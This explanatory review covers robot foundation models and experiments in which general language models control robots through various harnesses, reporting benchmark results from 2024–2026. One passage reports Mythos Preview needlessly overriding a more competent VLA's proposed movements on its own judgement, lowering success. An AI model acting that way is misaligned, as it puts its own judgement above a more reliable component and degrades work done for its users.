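Generating movements one token at a time is slow. Controlling a hand with eight numbers 50 times a second would require 400 tokens a second, and the largest RT-2 model could produce only one to three movements a second. Physical Intelligence's π0, from 2024, therefore added an "action expert", a smaller network that takes the language model's internal activity as input and produces up to a second of movement at once. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a smooth motion in a few steps.

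This made the robot faster but could damage the language model. When training starts, the action expert's weights are random, so its errors are large. The gradients of those errors, which measure how changing each weight would affect them, pass back into the language model and alter weights that already hold useful knowledge, such as what a spoon looks like. The robot may then reach smoothly for the wrong object. Driess, Springenberg, Ichter and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that this slowed training and left robots worse at following instructions.

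Their remedy is to block those gradients. If θ stands for the language model's weights, ordinary training changes them in proportion to

−(∂L_tokens/∂θ + ∂L_motion/∂θ)

where L_motion is the action expert's error and L_tokens is the error in predicting tokens. Knowledge insulation deletes the second term. The action expert still reads everything the language model computes, and it still trains on its own errors, but those errors no longer change the language model.

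The language model has to learn about movement some other way. Freezing it completely did not work, because the features needed to describe a photograph are not enough to control a robot. During training, it also predicts a compressed version of the same movements as tokens, a format it can already handle, and it continues to train on text and images from the web. With both measures, the robots learned and moved quickly and followed instructions better.

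The remedy goes somewhat against the spirit of end-to-end training, in which every error can change every weight. Engineers put a boundary back in the middle of the network. The network still learns what to pass across it, but the engineers chose its position and the direction in which corrections could travel.

### Practice and memory in the newer robot models

Physical Intelligence tested the value of general robot training on the Robot Olympics, a set of tasks it had not chosen. The company fine-tuned its π0.6 model on each task, using under nine hours of recordings for most. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. A standard vision and language model, fine-tuned the same way but without the earlier robot training, succeeded at none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through. This agrees with the results from RT-2. Knowledge from the web helps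 a robot decide what to do, but the robot needs experience of many movements to learn another one quickly.

π\*0.6, a version the company released in November 2025, also learns from its own practice. It starts with demonstrations, then makes its own attempts while people sometimes take over to correct it. A second network learns to estimate how far each attempt is from success. If it predicts 40 seconds remaining before a two-second movement and 30 seconds after it, the movement has saved eight seconds. During training, such movements are labelled "good" and the rest "bad". When the robot is in use, its network is given the "good" label so that it produces movements of that kind. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot's weights do not change while it works, because the developers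 train on its experience afterwards, in batches.

*MEM* (Torne et al., 2026) added working memory. A compressed video of recent moments lets the robot remember an object now hidden by its own arm, and a running text summary records which stages of the job are complete. Robots with this memory did jobs lasting up to 15 minutes, such as making a grilled cheese sandwich, and could change their approach after a failed attempt. The tea robot could use the same kind of summary to keep track of whether the kettle has boiled.

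Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model (VLA), and it can control anything from tabletop arms to whole humanoids. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists some of the gains over an earlier model. The success rate rose from 5% to 100% for picking up pastries with tongs, from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox, from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, and from 0% to only 40% for folding trousers.

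In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked out car parts and put them in the right containers with a 96% success rate. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the hands and arms, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The company did not say how many attempts the figure covers, as 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Jeff Cardenas, who heads Apptronik, the robot's maker, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real line, 智东西 reports.

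Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, supplied some of the practice by building simulations from pictures of real scenes and generating thousands of variations for training. It also suggested from video why a robot had failed. Much of the learning is therefore becoming automatic, but it still happens before the robot is deployed. Adapting to a new body also happens before deployment. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that a smaller model could adapt to an unfamiliar robot from a few hours of data.

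| System | Perception | Robotic control | Working memory | Learning from its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | Yes | Yes | Last 1,024 tokens | None |
| PaLM-E | Yes | In separate policies | Text of the plan so far | None |
| RT-2 | Yes | Yes | Almost none | None |
| π\*0.6 | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Between uses |
| π0.6 with MEM | Yes | Yes | Recent video and a written summary | Adjusts within a task; weights fixed |
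| Gemini Robotics 2.5 with ER | Yes | Yes | ER tracks the job | Between uses, in developers' training |

Researchers began training perception and control together in one network early on, and they are now adding working memory. Unlike the small Atari robot, none of these systems changes its weights during use. End-to-end training has so far helped much less with online learning than with perception, control and working memory.

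### How far the skills carry over

If one network trained on everything acquires general abilities, those abilities should transfer to places and objects outside its training. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence on 14 robot tasks in February 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. They concluded that this transfer was the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations showed a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advised against assuming that such a robot could do more unless someone had tested it.

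Laundry and tidying were the best exceptions. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never seen. An earlier model, trained on data from around 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in new homes almost as well as a model trained on the test homes, though it often needed more than one try. Broad training also seems to do little harm to performance on the original tasks. Rivière and Denain cite a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, in which a fine-tuned general model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly every task.

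The limits appear in small details. In the key demonstrations, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Nobody had tested a dishwashing robot on a nearly full machine or on dried food. No robot had made pasta or a salad, or used its existing skills to learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations. A tea-making robot of that period might have coped with a new kitchen but failed to operate a kettle with an unfamiliar switch.

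Gemini Robotics 2.5, released nine months after the review, greatly improved dexterity. The factory trial is also good evidence that a skill learned in a laboratory can work in a workplace. But the robot had trained for that job, so the trial gives little evidence of how it would do at another job, or in a home with an unfamiliar kettle.

### Whether joining has become unnecessary

Robot experiments provide fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the component-assembly argument, in which engineers connect finished parts with software. Driess and colleagues attached an action expert to an excellent, already trained language model. Keeping the language model frozen did not produce a capable robot, and training both parts without restriction damaged the language model's existing knowledge. The two parts worked well together only after carefully designed further training.

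A looser version of the argument still holds, because all the ingredients of these robots already existed, and combining them took ingenuity and data rather than a new theory of intelligence. The parts were still joined, but inside the network. Instead of designing message formats, engineers had to choose what to train on, in what proportions, and which errors may change which weights. That can be much easier, because training finds thousands of small connections that no engineer could list, but the result can be harder to inspect because the parts have no readable interface between them.

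Some functions still sit outside the main network. Gemini Robotics 2.5 relied on a separate model to follow the job, and it has another mechanism that steers its movements away from hazards. In some tests in autumn 2026, general language models outranked policies trained specially for robots, which suggests that connecting a separate model can still work well if the connection is well chosen. Designs over the next few years will most likely mix the two approaches, using learned connections where a hand has to respond to what a camera sees within a fraction of a second, and words or software calls where a decision can wait a few seconds.

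## How the connection to a robot changes what a language model can do

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, measured how much the choice of connection matters by having twelve language models control the same robots through several interfaces. This is close to a direct test of the second premise of the component-assembly argument, that engineers can join finished parts without losing quality. The models were from early 2026 or before, and newer ones soon achieved higher success rates, so the differences between interfaces are now more useful than the rates themselves.

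### Four ways to control the same robot

The simplest bodies, all in a physics simulator, included a pendulum to balance, a hopping leg, and TwinFlipper, a new game like pinball in which the model had to keep a ball in the air. The harder bodies were a robot dog with 12 joints (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid with 29 joints (the Unitree G1), and an arm with seven joints that worked in simulated kitchens. The researchers also ran some trials on a real Go2.

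| Way of control | What the language model supplies | What moves the robot between its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | Each force or hand movement | Nothing |
| Written code | A Python program that turns sensor readings into movements | The program |
| Training a policy | The reward, the network design and the training schedule | The newly trained policy |
| Supervising a pretrained policy | Instructions or corrections | The pretrained policy |

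The last column matters because language models are slow. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright, but models that answered without first reasoning produced only 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model decided, except for the arm, which doesn't fall over while it waits. The scores for direct control of the toys and legged robots therefore show what a model might do if it were 200 to 400 times faster.

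Even with unlimited time, the models were poor at controlling joints. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the robot dog balanced by commanding its joints directly but could not make it stand up. No model got the humanoid to its feet by any method. Programs the models wrote worked better for the dog, and the best ones balanced it for nearly two seconds, long enough to count as stable. A program can react at full speed, and the model can rewrite it after a failure. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at a set of tasks with a robot dog, though none of the people were robotics experts.

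The models could make more mistakes when training a policy because they also had to design the practice environment and the reward. On the toys, nearly all of them did worse this way than with written code. The exception was GPT-5.4, which had played TwinFlipper rather badly through the other interfaces but was the only model that consistently trained a competent player. A ranking of models by "robotics ability" would therefore depend on which interface the test used.

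When a language model controls a robot by writing code, the interface depends on which functions the code is allowed to call. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. In the easier versions, a single function call carried out most of the steps needed to find or grasp an object. In the harder ones, the model had to combine basic steps itself, such as outlining the object in an image and solving for the joint angles that would reach it. Success rose steadily as the functions did more, so some of the models' apparent skill came from the engineers who wrote the functions.

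The models could recover much of that loss by trying again. When Gemini 3 Pro could run its code, read a description of what had changed and correct the program, it did as well with basic functions as with convenient ones. Basic functions also let a program do things the functions' designers had not planned for, such as switching to another way of finding an object when the usual one fails.

### Supervising a policy that is better at the job

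The clearest test of connecting a language model to a robot used the arm. Each model made five attempts at each of 40 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, a standard robotics benchmark. One task, for example, was to put a plate on the stove. Under direct control, the model sent seven numbers at a time to move the hand and gripper, then received new images and readings from force sensors. It had to use the images to work out where the objects were.

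The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of these attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200. Newer models often reached or touched the right object before failing.

The researchers then added MolmoAct, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. MolmoAct estimates the depth of the scene, sketches a path for the hand across the camera image, and then outputs a movement. The language model could accept, edit or replace each proposed movement. Every language model did far better with this help than alone, but worse than MolmoAct by itself. The paper *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports MolmoAct's success rate on LIBERO as 86.6%, though Anthropic's conditions may have differed.

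So the second premise failed here only for the VLA, which performed worse when the language model supervised it. The language model still gained competent control of a robot arm.

Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, reduced the VLA's performance more than the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did. It too often replaced the proposed movement when accepting it would have worked. Berman and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on its own judgement, which was good in many other tests. But when moving the arm, Mythos Preview had succeeded in only one attempt in eighteen, so each unnecessary override put a less skilled controller in charge. An override may also have left the hand in a position that was rare in MolmoAct's training, which would make the next proposal worse.

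A supervisor does not have to be very bad to lower the score. Let *s* be the share of attempts that the VLA would complete alone, *b* the share of those successes that the supervisor spoils, and *r* the share of failures that it rescues. Together they succeed at a rate of

*s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*r*

and supervision helps only if (1 − *s*)*r* is larger than *sb*. With *s* at 0.866, *r* has to be about six and a half times *b*. For example, a supervisor that rescues 30% of failures and spoils 10% of successes brings the rate down from 86.6% to about 82%. If the VLA cannot do the task at all, there are no successes to spoil, and the same supervisor would raise the rate from zero to 30%.

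Berman and colleagues tested the models on three new tasks in familiar kitchens, where MolmoAct alone failed every time. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did slightly better, and only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Its tendency to override MolmoAct probably helped, since most of MolmoAct's proposals were wrong on these tasks. The oldest Claude models accepted proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, so their acceptance apparently didn't depend on whether the proposals were good. Each model had only 36 attempts, which is enough to show a gain but not to measure it precisely.

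VLAs are prone to this sort of failure. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models that passed more than 90% of the standard LIBERO tests fell to 0% when the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings changed. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers had replaced the target with an unrelated object. The models had memorised movements that suited the original scenes. Fu and colleagues compared a VLA called π0.5 with an agent that wrote code and had no training on these tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time and the agent 14% to 18%. A general model can therefore help make up for a VLA's weakness with changed instructions, even when it is much worse at the movements themselves.

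### Telling the model where things are

In the navigation tests, the researchers gave the models a ready-made walking policy for the robot dog. The model set the forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and the policy moved the legs. The eleven tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after all the landmarks had vanished. Mythos Preview's combined score was 54 out of 100, and Opus 4.6's was about 40. Now that the policy handled walking, the models failed mostly because they lost track of where the robot was.

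A compass, which added the robot's heading in degrees to each image, helped every model tested. On the arm, the best aid was a cursor, a small red X that the model could move around the gripper camera's image to look up what was at that point and how far away it was. The cursor raised Mythos Preview's success on ten of the kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. A real depth sensor might help less, because a simulator can give exact answers.

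Most of the extra images had little effect. Depth maps and coloured outlines around objects made almost no difference to the arm's performance. A camera behind the robot dog raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The model had to extract the useful information from these images, whereas the compass and the cursor gave it the one number it needed. Extra reasoning before each action also made little difference for most models.

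A visual aid can also mislead a model. The researchers drew a cross at the centre of the real robot dog's camera image, and Opus 4.6 used it to correct its course along a hallway. Later, the model judged that a small bin was safely to the left of the cross and steered the robot straight into it. The robot caught its leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before someone stopped it. No model managed a full lap of the office corridors.

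Raw images helped some models more than others. Older Claude models did better on the arm when another model described the scene in words, because they could not get enough detail from the picture. Fu and colleagues, testing models from 2025, found that a written account of what had changed helped the models write better robot code, while adding the image itself made the results worse. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse on the arm with a scene description, which left out things they could see, so an interface designed for a model with weak vision can hold back a stronger one.

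### Short memories and limited practice

Berman and colleagues tested how much the models used their memory of an attempt by deleting all but the first 10 turns and either the last 12 or the last 6. They kept the first turns because without them the models forgot basic conventions and repeated themselves. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse with the shortened history, and some models improved, perhaps because old material had been confusing them.

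This is weaker evidence about working memory than it looks, because in most of these tasks the current image shows nearly everything needed to choose the next movement. Making tea would need more memory. Still, the result suggests that the models adjusted to their last few actions but built up little understanding of the attempt as a whole.

The models learned from practice on easy problems. In one test, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out every movement command in advance, with no camera to correct its course. Most models did badly at first. Mythos Preview did well after seeing one practice run, and the others needed several. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even once after twenty practice runs. Practice had helped the models find a sequence of commands that fitted one hallway, but it had not made them better planners.

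Similarly, on the toy tasks, newer Claude models mostly started no better than older ones but improved more over repeated attempts. All of this learning took place in the context window, so it was not online learning in the strict sense.

### A robot that only had to drive

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, had already tried removing the movement problem almost completely. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. The model could take photographs, read a map, send messages and give the robot coordinates to drive to, while ordinary navigation software avoided obstacles. The job, fetching butter for someone in an office, had five parts. The researchers tested the parts separately and then together, running each test five times per model.

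The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs. Three people who operated the robot through the same tools averaged 95%, although nobody had told them the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 40% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
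| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in stages of at most four metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole job | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Simple driving commands did not enable the models to work out what the task required. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. In the route test, models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, which went through walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of its five runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed attempts had nudged the robot around the corner.

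Some failures came from what the researchers had or hadn't told the models. Early in testing, a model drove the robot down some stairs because nobody had told it that the robot had wheels. The standing instructions also described a busy office and told the robot not to ask unnecessary questions, which may have discouraged it from checking that someone had taken the butter. People also failed that test a third of the time.

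Sharrock and colleagues also concluded that special training for robots had not helped, since Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 scored only 27%. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the gap is four runs out of 30 and the robot model may have been built on a smaller version of Gemini. The robot model also lost three runs by asking too many questions.

### What still held for stronger models

In September 2026, Isola wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* that the old limits on language models in robotics were "starting to melt away", although delay and reliability remained problems. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes tests from November in which models controlled a simulated G1 humanoid through household and industrial tasks. Every model had failed Anthropic's earlier standing test with the G1.

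In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on which lessons about connecting a model to a robot still hold. They gave GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated arm and changed one part of the harness at a time, keeping whatever worked best before trying the next change. The starting figures below differ for this reason. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

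| Change to the connection | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model work out joint angles without the usual geometry software | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Choose the next movement while the robot is still making the last one | 58.3% | 51.7% |
| Add written reminders based on past failures | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Remove the camera on the wrist | 65.0% | 30.0% |
| Use sharper images | 65.0% | 83.3% |
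| Let the model choose when to hand control to a VLA | 90.0% | 58.3% |
| Have a VLA propose each movement for the model to refine | 90.0% | 96.7% |

Leaving the details of movement to other software still helped a great deal. Astra was good at deciding where the hand should go but much worse at calculating how each joint should turn to get it there. This division of labour would probably help language models of any ability, because the geometry software is fast and exact, and even a better model would gain little by doing the calculations itself.

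Precise position information also remained valuable. Astra misjudged where things were by an average of 14 centimetres with small images and nine with sharper ones. The wrist camera helped for a similar reason to Anthropic's cursor, since it gave the model a close view of where the hand had to act. So extra images can still help, despite the earlier result. Poor perception has also persisted across several generations of models in other tests. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that recent Claude models often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot, though they handled written versions of the same situations well.

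Deleting old images from Astra's history made little difference to its success, much as in Anthropic's test. Both studies used fairly short tasks, though, so this may not hold for jobs that last an hour. The speed problem is now one of prediction. Astra could control an arm that waited for it, but to plan a movement while the arm was still moving, it had to predict where the arm would be when the plan was ready, and it was not good at this.

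Astra also misjudged what the VLA could do, but its error was the opposite of Mythos Preview's, which had relied too little on a good policy. When Astra could choose at each step between acting itself and handing over to the VLA, it handed over most of the time, even when the VLA was unreliable.

Having Astra refine the VLA's proposals worked better, and may have beaten Astra alone. Anthropic had used almost the same arrangement and lost performance. The results probably differed because MolmoAct was much better than its supervisors at the familiar kitchen tasks, whereas Astra was better than its VLA. Whichever part is more reliable at the current task should therefore make the final decision, and that can change whenever someone improves one of them. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the language model a record of the VLA's successes and failures, or an estimate of the VLA's confidence at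 each step, but have not yet tried either.

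## General language models in charge of robots, autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and advertised it mainly for operating a computer. The demonstrations included three-dimensional models of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission, which made people wonder whether Astra could handle physical space too. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm with a set of paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), the results were astonishingly good after five rounds.

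In many of the tests that followed, general language models matched or beat policies built only for robots. The testers mostly connected the models to robots with ordinary software, without retraining the models, so the results are direct evidence on whether existing components only need to be combined.

### Five practice runs with a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis included practice in its November test, AA-Robotics-Sim, which followed an October preview with physical robot arms. Each model wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks ranged from playing a melody on a toy piano to carrying a box to a shelf. One task that would suit the tea robot was to pour at least 150 millilitres of water from a kettle through a coffee dripper, spilling no more than 5%.

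For each task, a model had five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. It then kept only the files it had written, which could hold notes, code or instructions to itself. It was scored on ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and other details, such as a new melody. Every scored attempt began from a fresh copy of the same files, so the model could not use what it learned in one scored scene to do better in the next.

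GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 managed 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41. Astra never failed at playing the piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, and every model walked to its goal in every navigation attempt. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes. It succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six. Together, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

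Only the files carried over from practice to the scored attempts, so anything a model learned had to be saved as text or code. The scores reflect both what a model learned in practice and what it could do from the start, so they do not by themselves show how much the notes helped. The laundry result suggests a limit, since five practice runs evidently gave no model a method that worked. Notes about failures can rule out some methods but may not lead to one that works.

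### What Astra gained from studying demonstrations

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and its partners measured more directly what notes contribute. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the original Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robots. When a benchmark came with recordings of successful attempts, which developers normally use to train dedicated policies, Astra studied those first. It wrote itself a package of instructions, sample movements, reference pictures and small programs, which the researchers then froze. Every test began in a fresh session with that package, and Astra's weights never changed.

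Astra adapted the recorded movements rather than replaying them. While loading balls into a box with two hands, it corrected for a 4 to 5 centimetre difference in the height of the work surface. In another task, it changed how it picked up a camera after its first attempt slipped.

Studying the demonstrations raised Astra's success from 70.8% to 90.8% on four humanoid tasks, and from 15.6% to 29.7% on RoboDojo, a harder benchmark for a two-armed robot. The benefit shrank as the tests differed more from the recordings. For one group of RoboDojo tasks that had no demonstrations, Astra relied on a package from the other groups and did worse than in any of those groups. Even a relevant demonstration does not always help. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Cai and colleagues, found that showing Astra a single demonstration lowered its success on RoboDojo.

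A language model can turn someone else's experience into notes and use them well on a very similar task. This meets the looser definition of online learning but not the stricter one, and there is little sign that these notes combine into a general skill.

### Near-perfect scores and the conditions behind them

Cai and colleagues also let Astra take up to ten times as many movement steps as each benchmark normally allows. The table compares both results with the best dedicated robot policy published by 12 October.

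| Benchmark | Best dedicated policy | Astra at the normal limit | Astra at up to ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO (household tasks with altered scenes) | 50.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long (long chains of skills) | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| SIMPLE (humanoid handling objects) | 92.5% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| DexJoCo (dexterous hands) | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| RoboLab (no demonstrations available) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
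| RoboDojo (two arms) | 29.6% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| Bench2Dex (two dexterous hands) | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| LHPR-VLN (long routes through buildings) | 2.4% | 25.4% | 28.9% |

The LIBERO-PRO result is a striking change from earlier results. Some VLAs had failed completely on altered scenes, and the models that Berman and colleagues reported on in July had nearly always failed even the ordinary LIBERO tasks under direct control. Astra had more help than those models, including notes from an earlier exploration phase and software that converted a point in the image to a position in space, but that help could hardly explain the whole difference.

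The choice of figure matters most on RoboDojo. Astra scored 81.9% when allowed ten times the normal number of steps, but 27.6% within the normal limit, slightly below the best dedicated policy's 29.6% under that same limit. Together, Astra and π0.5, a VLA trained on RoboDojo, scored 54.2% within the normal limit. Cai and colleagues list the dedicated policies only at the normal limit, so it is unclear how much those policies would have gained from extra steps.

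The extra steps measure an ability to recover from mistakes. With them, Astra completed about three quarters of the RoboDojo attempts that it had not finished within the normal limit, because it could often see that a movement had failed and try another. A policy that repeated its mistakes would gain much less. But the simulator paused while Astra was computing. The normal RoboDojo limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, and Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With the longer limit, an attempt took more than three hours on average.

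Astra was slow even on tasks it had almost mastered. On LIBERO-Long++, which is related to Ultra-Long but shorter, it succeeded 97.5% of the time within the normal limit, but each attempt took about 53 minutes and a million tokens, which cost about a dollar by the researchers' rule of thumb. An attempt at Ultra-Long took nearly two hours and about nine million tokens.

Extra steps did not fix some failures. In one RoboDojo task, Astra treated a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image. In another, after putting away a laptop and hanging up headphones, it went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand. Extra steps also could not return spilled liquid to the cup. All three problems would matter to a robot making tea, but only the spill would be equally hard for a person.

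### How much the harness contributes

Since the connection made such a difference to earlier models, some of Astra's success may be due to the software around it. Cai and colleagues tested this on RoboDojo by keeping Astra the same and changing how it worked with the VLA.

| Arrangement, within the normal step limit | Success | Tokens used by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
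| VLA alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals and the VLA carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Astra checks every movement the VLA proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 million |
| Astra checks four proposed movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Astra studies demonstrations and checks the VLA's proposals | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

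The same two networks scored from 5.8% to 54.2%, depending on how they were combined. The lowest score came from the arrangement closest to the traditional split between planner and controller. Astra could not correct the VLA's mistakes in that arrangement, so the pair performed about as badly as the VLA alone.

The highest score is some of the best evidence that parts can make each other more useful. Studying demonstrations added 14.1 percentage points to Astra's score, and the better of the two checking arrangements added 10.3. If the gains had only added up, the combination would have scored about 40%, but it scored 14 points higher. The comparison is not exact, because Cai and colleagues used a slightly different arrangement for the combination, with two movements checked at a time. Still, this is the sort of gain Goertzel and Herd expected, and a VLA that failed in 93% of its own attempts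 contributed to it. The combination also used about seven and a half times as many tokens as Astra alone.

Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, compared three ways of connecting language models to a real robot (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). The robot was a two-armed machine from Trossen AI, and its low-level controller stayed the same throughout. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object in one container. In the harder one, it had to pick a named object from three and put it in the right one of two containers. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

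One approach used Astra as a programmer to write a conventional pipeline, in which one module found the object, another built a three-dimensional scene and a third planned the arm's path. One engineer could now build such a pipeline in a couple of evenings, when it had once taken several people months. The pipeline succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. It was good at finding the right object, but it failed on almost every object with an unusual shape, such as a clamp, because the code had not been written with such shapes in mind.

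In a second approach, Astra chose from a list of ready-made movements using written descriptions, and scored only 25% in the easier test. When it used the camera images and directed the movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes. The sample is small, with 18 successes against the pipeline's 6, but the gap is too large to be mostly luck.

Toropov's results suggest that a strong general model does not necessarily make separate modules easy to combine. Astra made it much quicker to write the software that joined them, but the resulting system still worked poorly. The successful version had fewer modules to join, because Astra did most of the perception and planning and some of the control.

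### Four models in the same harness

RoboColiseum, a simulated testing platform, did the opposite experiment, keeping the harness the same and changing the model. It published its comparison on 20 October, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). 新智元's longer account, *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, is openly promotional but gives many of the details.

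The platform has 78 tasks in four groups: following instructions, understanding space, coping with disturbances such as dim light, and general manipulation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, effectively a tie, with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon behind them. The general models easily outscored dedicated policies on instructions and space. But all four lost to a dedicated policy called Paimon in general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. This was the general models' weakest group and the one that depended most on movement.

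The researchers also removed pieces of the harness to see how each affected performance. Without a report of how far the robot's last movement had missed its target, Astra's success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. It also needed 35.6 decisions per task, up from 16.7, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Without depth information, success also fell to 80%.

The trial of working memory used four layouts of a task in which the robot put a block into a box. Astra succeeded in all four with its history and in only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement. Four layouts is a very small sample, but the failures are what one would expect from a system that cannot remember what it has just tried. In earlier trials, deleting old material made little difference, but those trials removed only part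 of the history, so Astra may need its last few attempts much more than the rest.

Hints sometimes helped. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it with both hands. On other tasks, more information did not help. Astra could not pick up a bowl with a dexterous hand even after the researchers described the geometry of the fingers and palm. It could pick up a phone and a network cable but could not plug in either one.

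### Real objects and a clock that keeps running

Cai and colleagues met the same difficulty with physical robots. Their eight robots ranged from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid, and Astra received no demonstrations for any of them. It relied on written information from a person, such as joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and for some robots, advice about the task. Most attempts had a one-hour limit. A person judged the outcome, and an operator stood by with an emergency stop.

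Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one robot arm, and completed 9 of 23 attempts at navigation and search on a wheeled robot. It failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts across three robots. On the real G1, it succeeded in two of three attempts to pick something up and drop it in place, though each took more than an hour. Astra spent about 90% of every run thinking. The manufacturer's controller handled the G1's walking.

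Trying again on a physical robot risked faults and overheating. Two of the three plug attempts on one arm ended when a collision triggered a fault. During repeated grasps, the finger joints of a robot hand stalled under the load and heated up to 62°C, which stopped the attempt. Another robot's torso overheated in both of its attempts to collect flowers. Retrying tripled Astra's RoboDojo score, but these problems put a much lower limit on what it can achieve on a physical machine, even with unlimited time.

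While Astra held a flower above a vase with one arm, that arm's wrist camera had no view of the opening. Astra moved its other arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, then put the flower in. It could not have learned this from most recorded demonstrations, because people who operate robots remotely usually watch the scene with their own eyes and so rarely move the robot just to see better. This is an example of perception and control working together without anyone designing the interaction between them.

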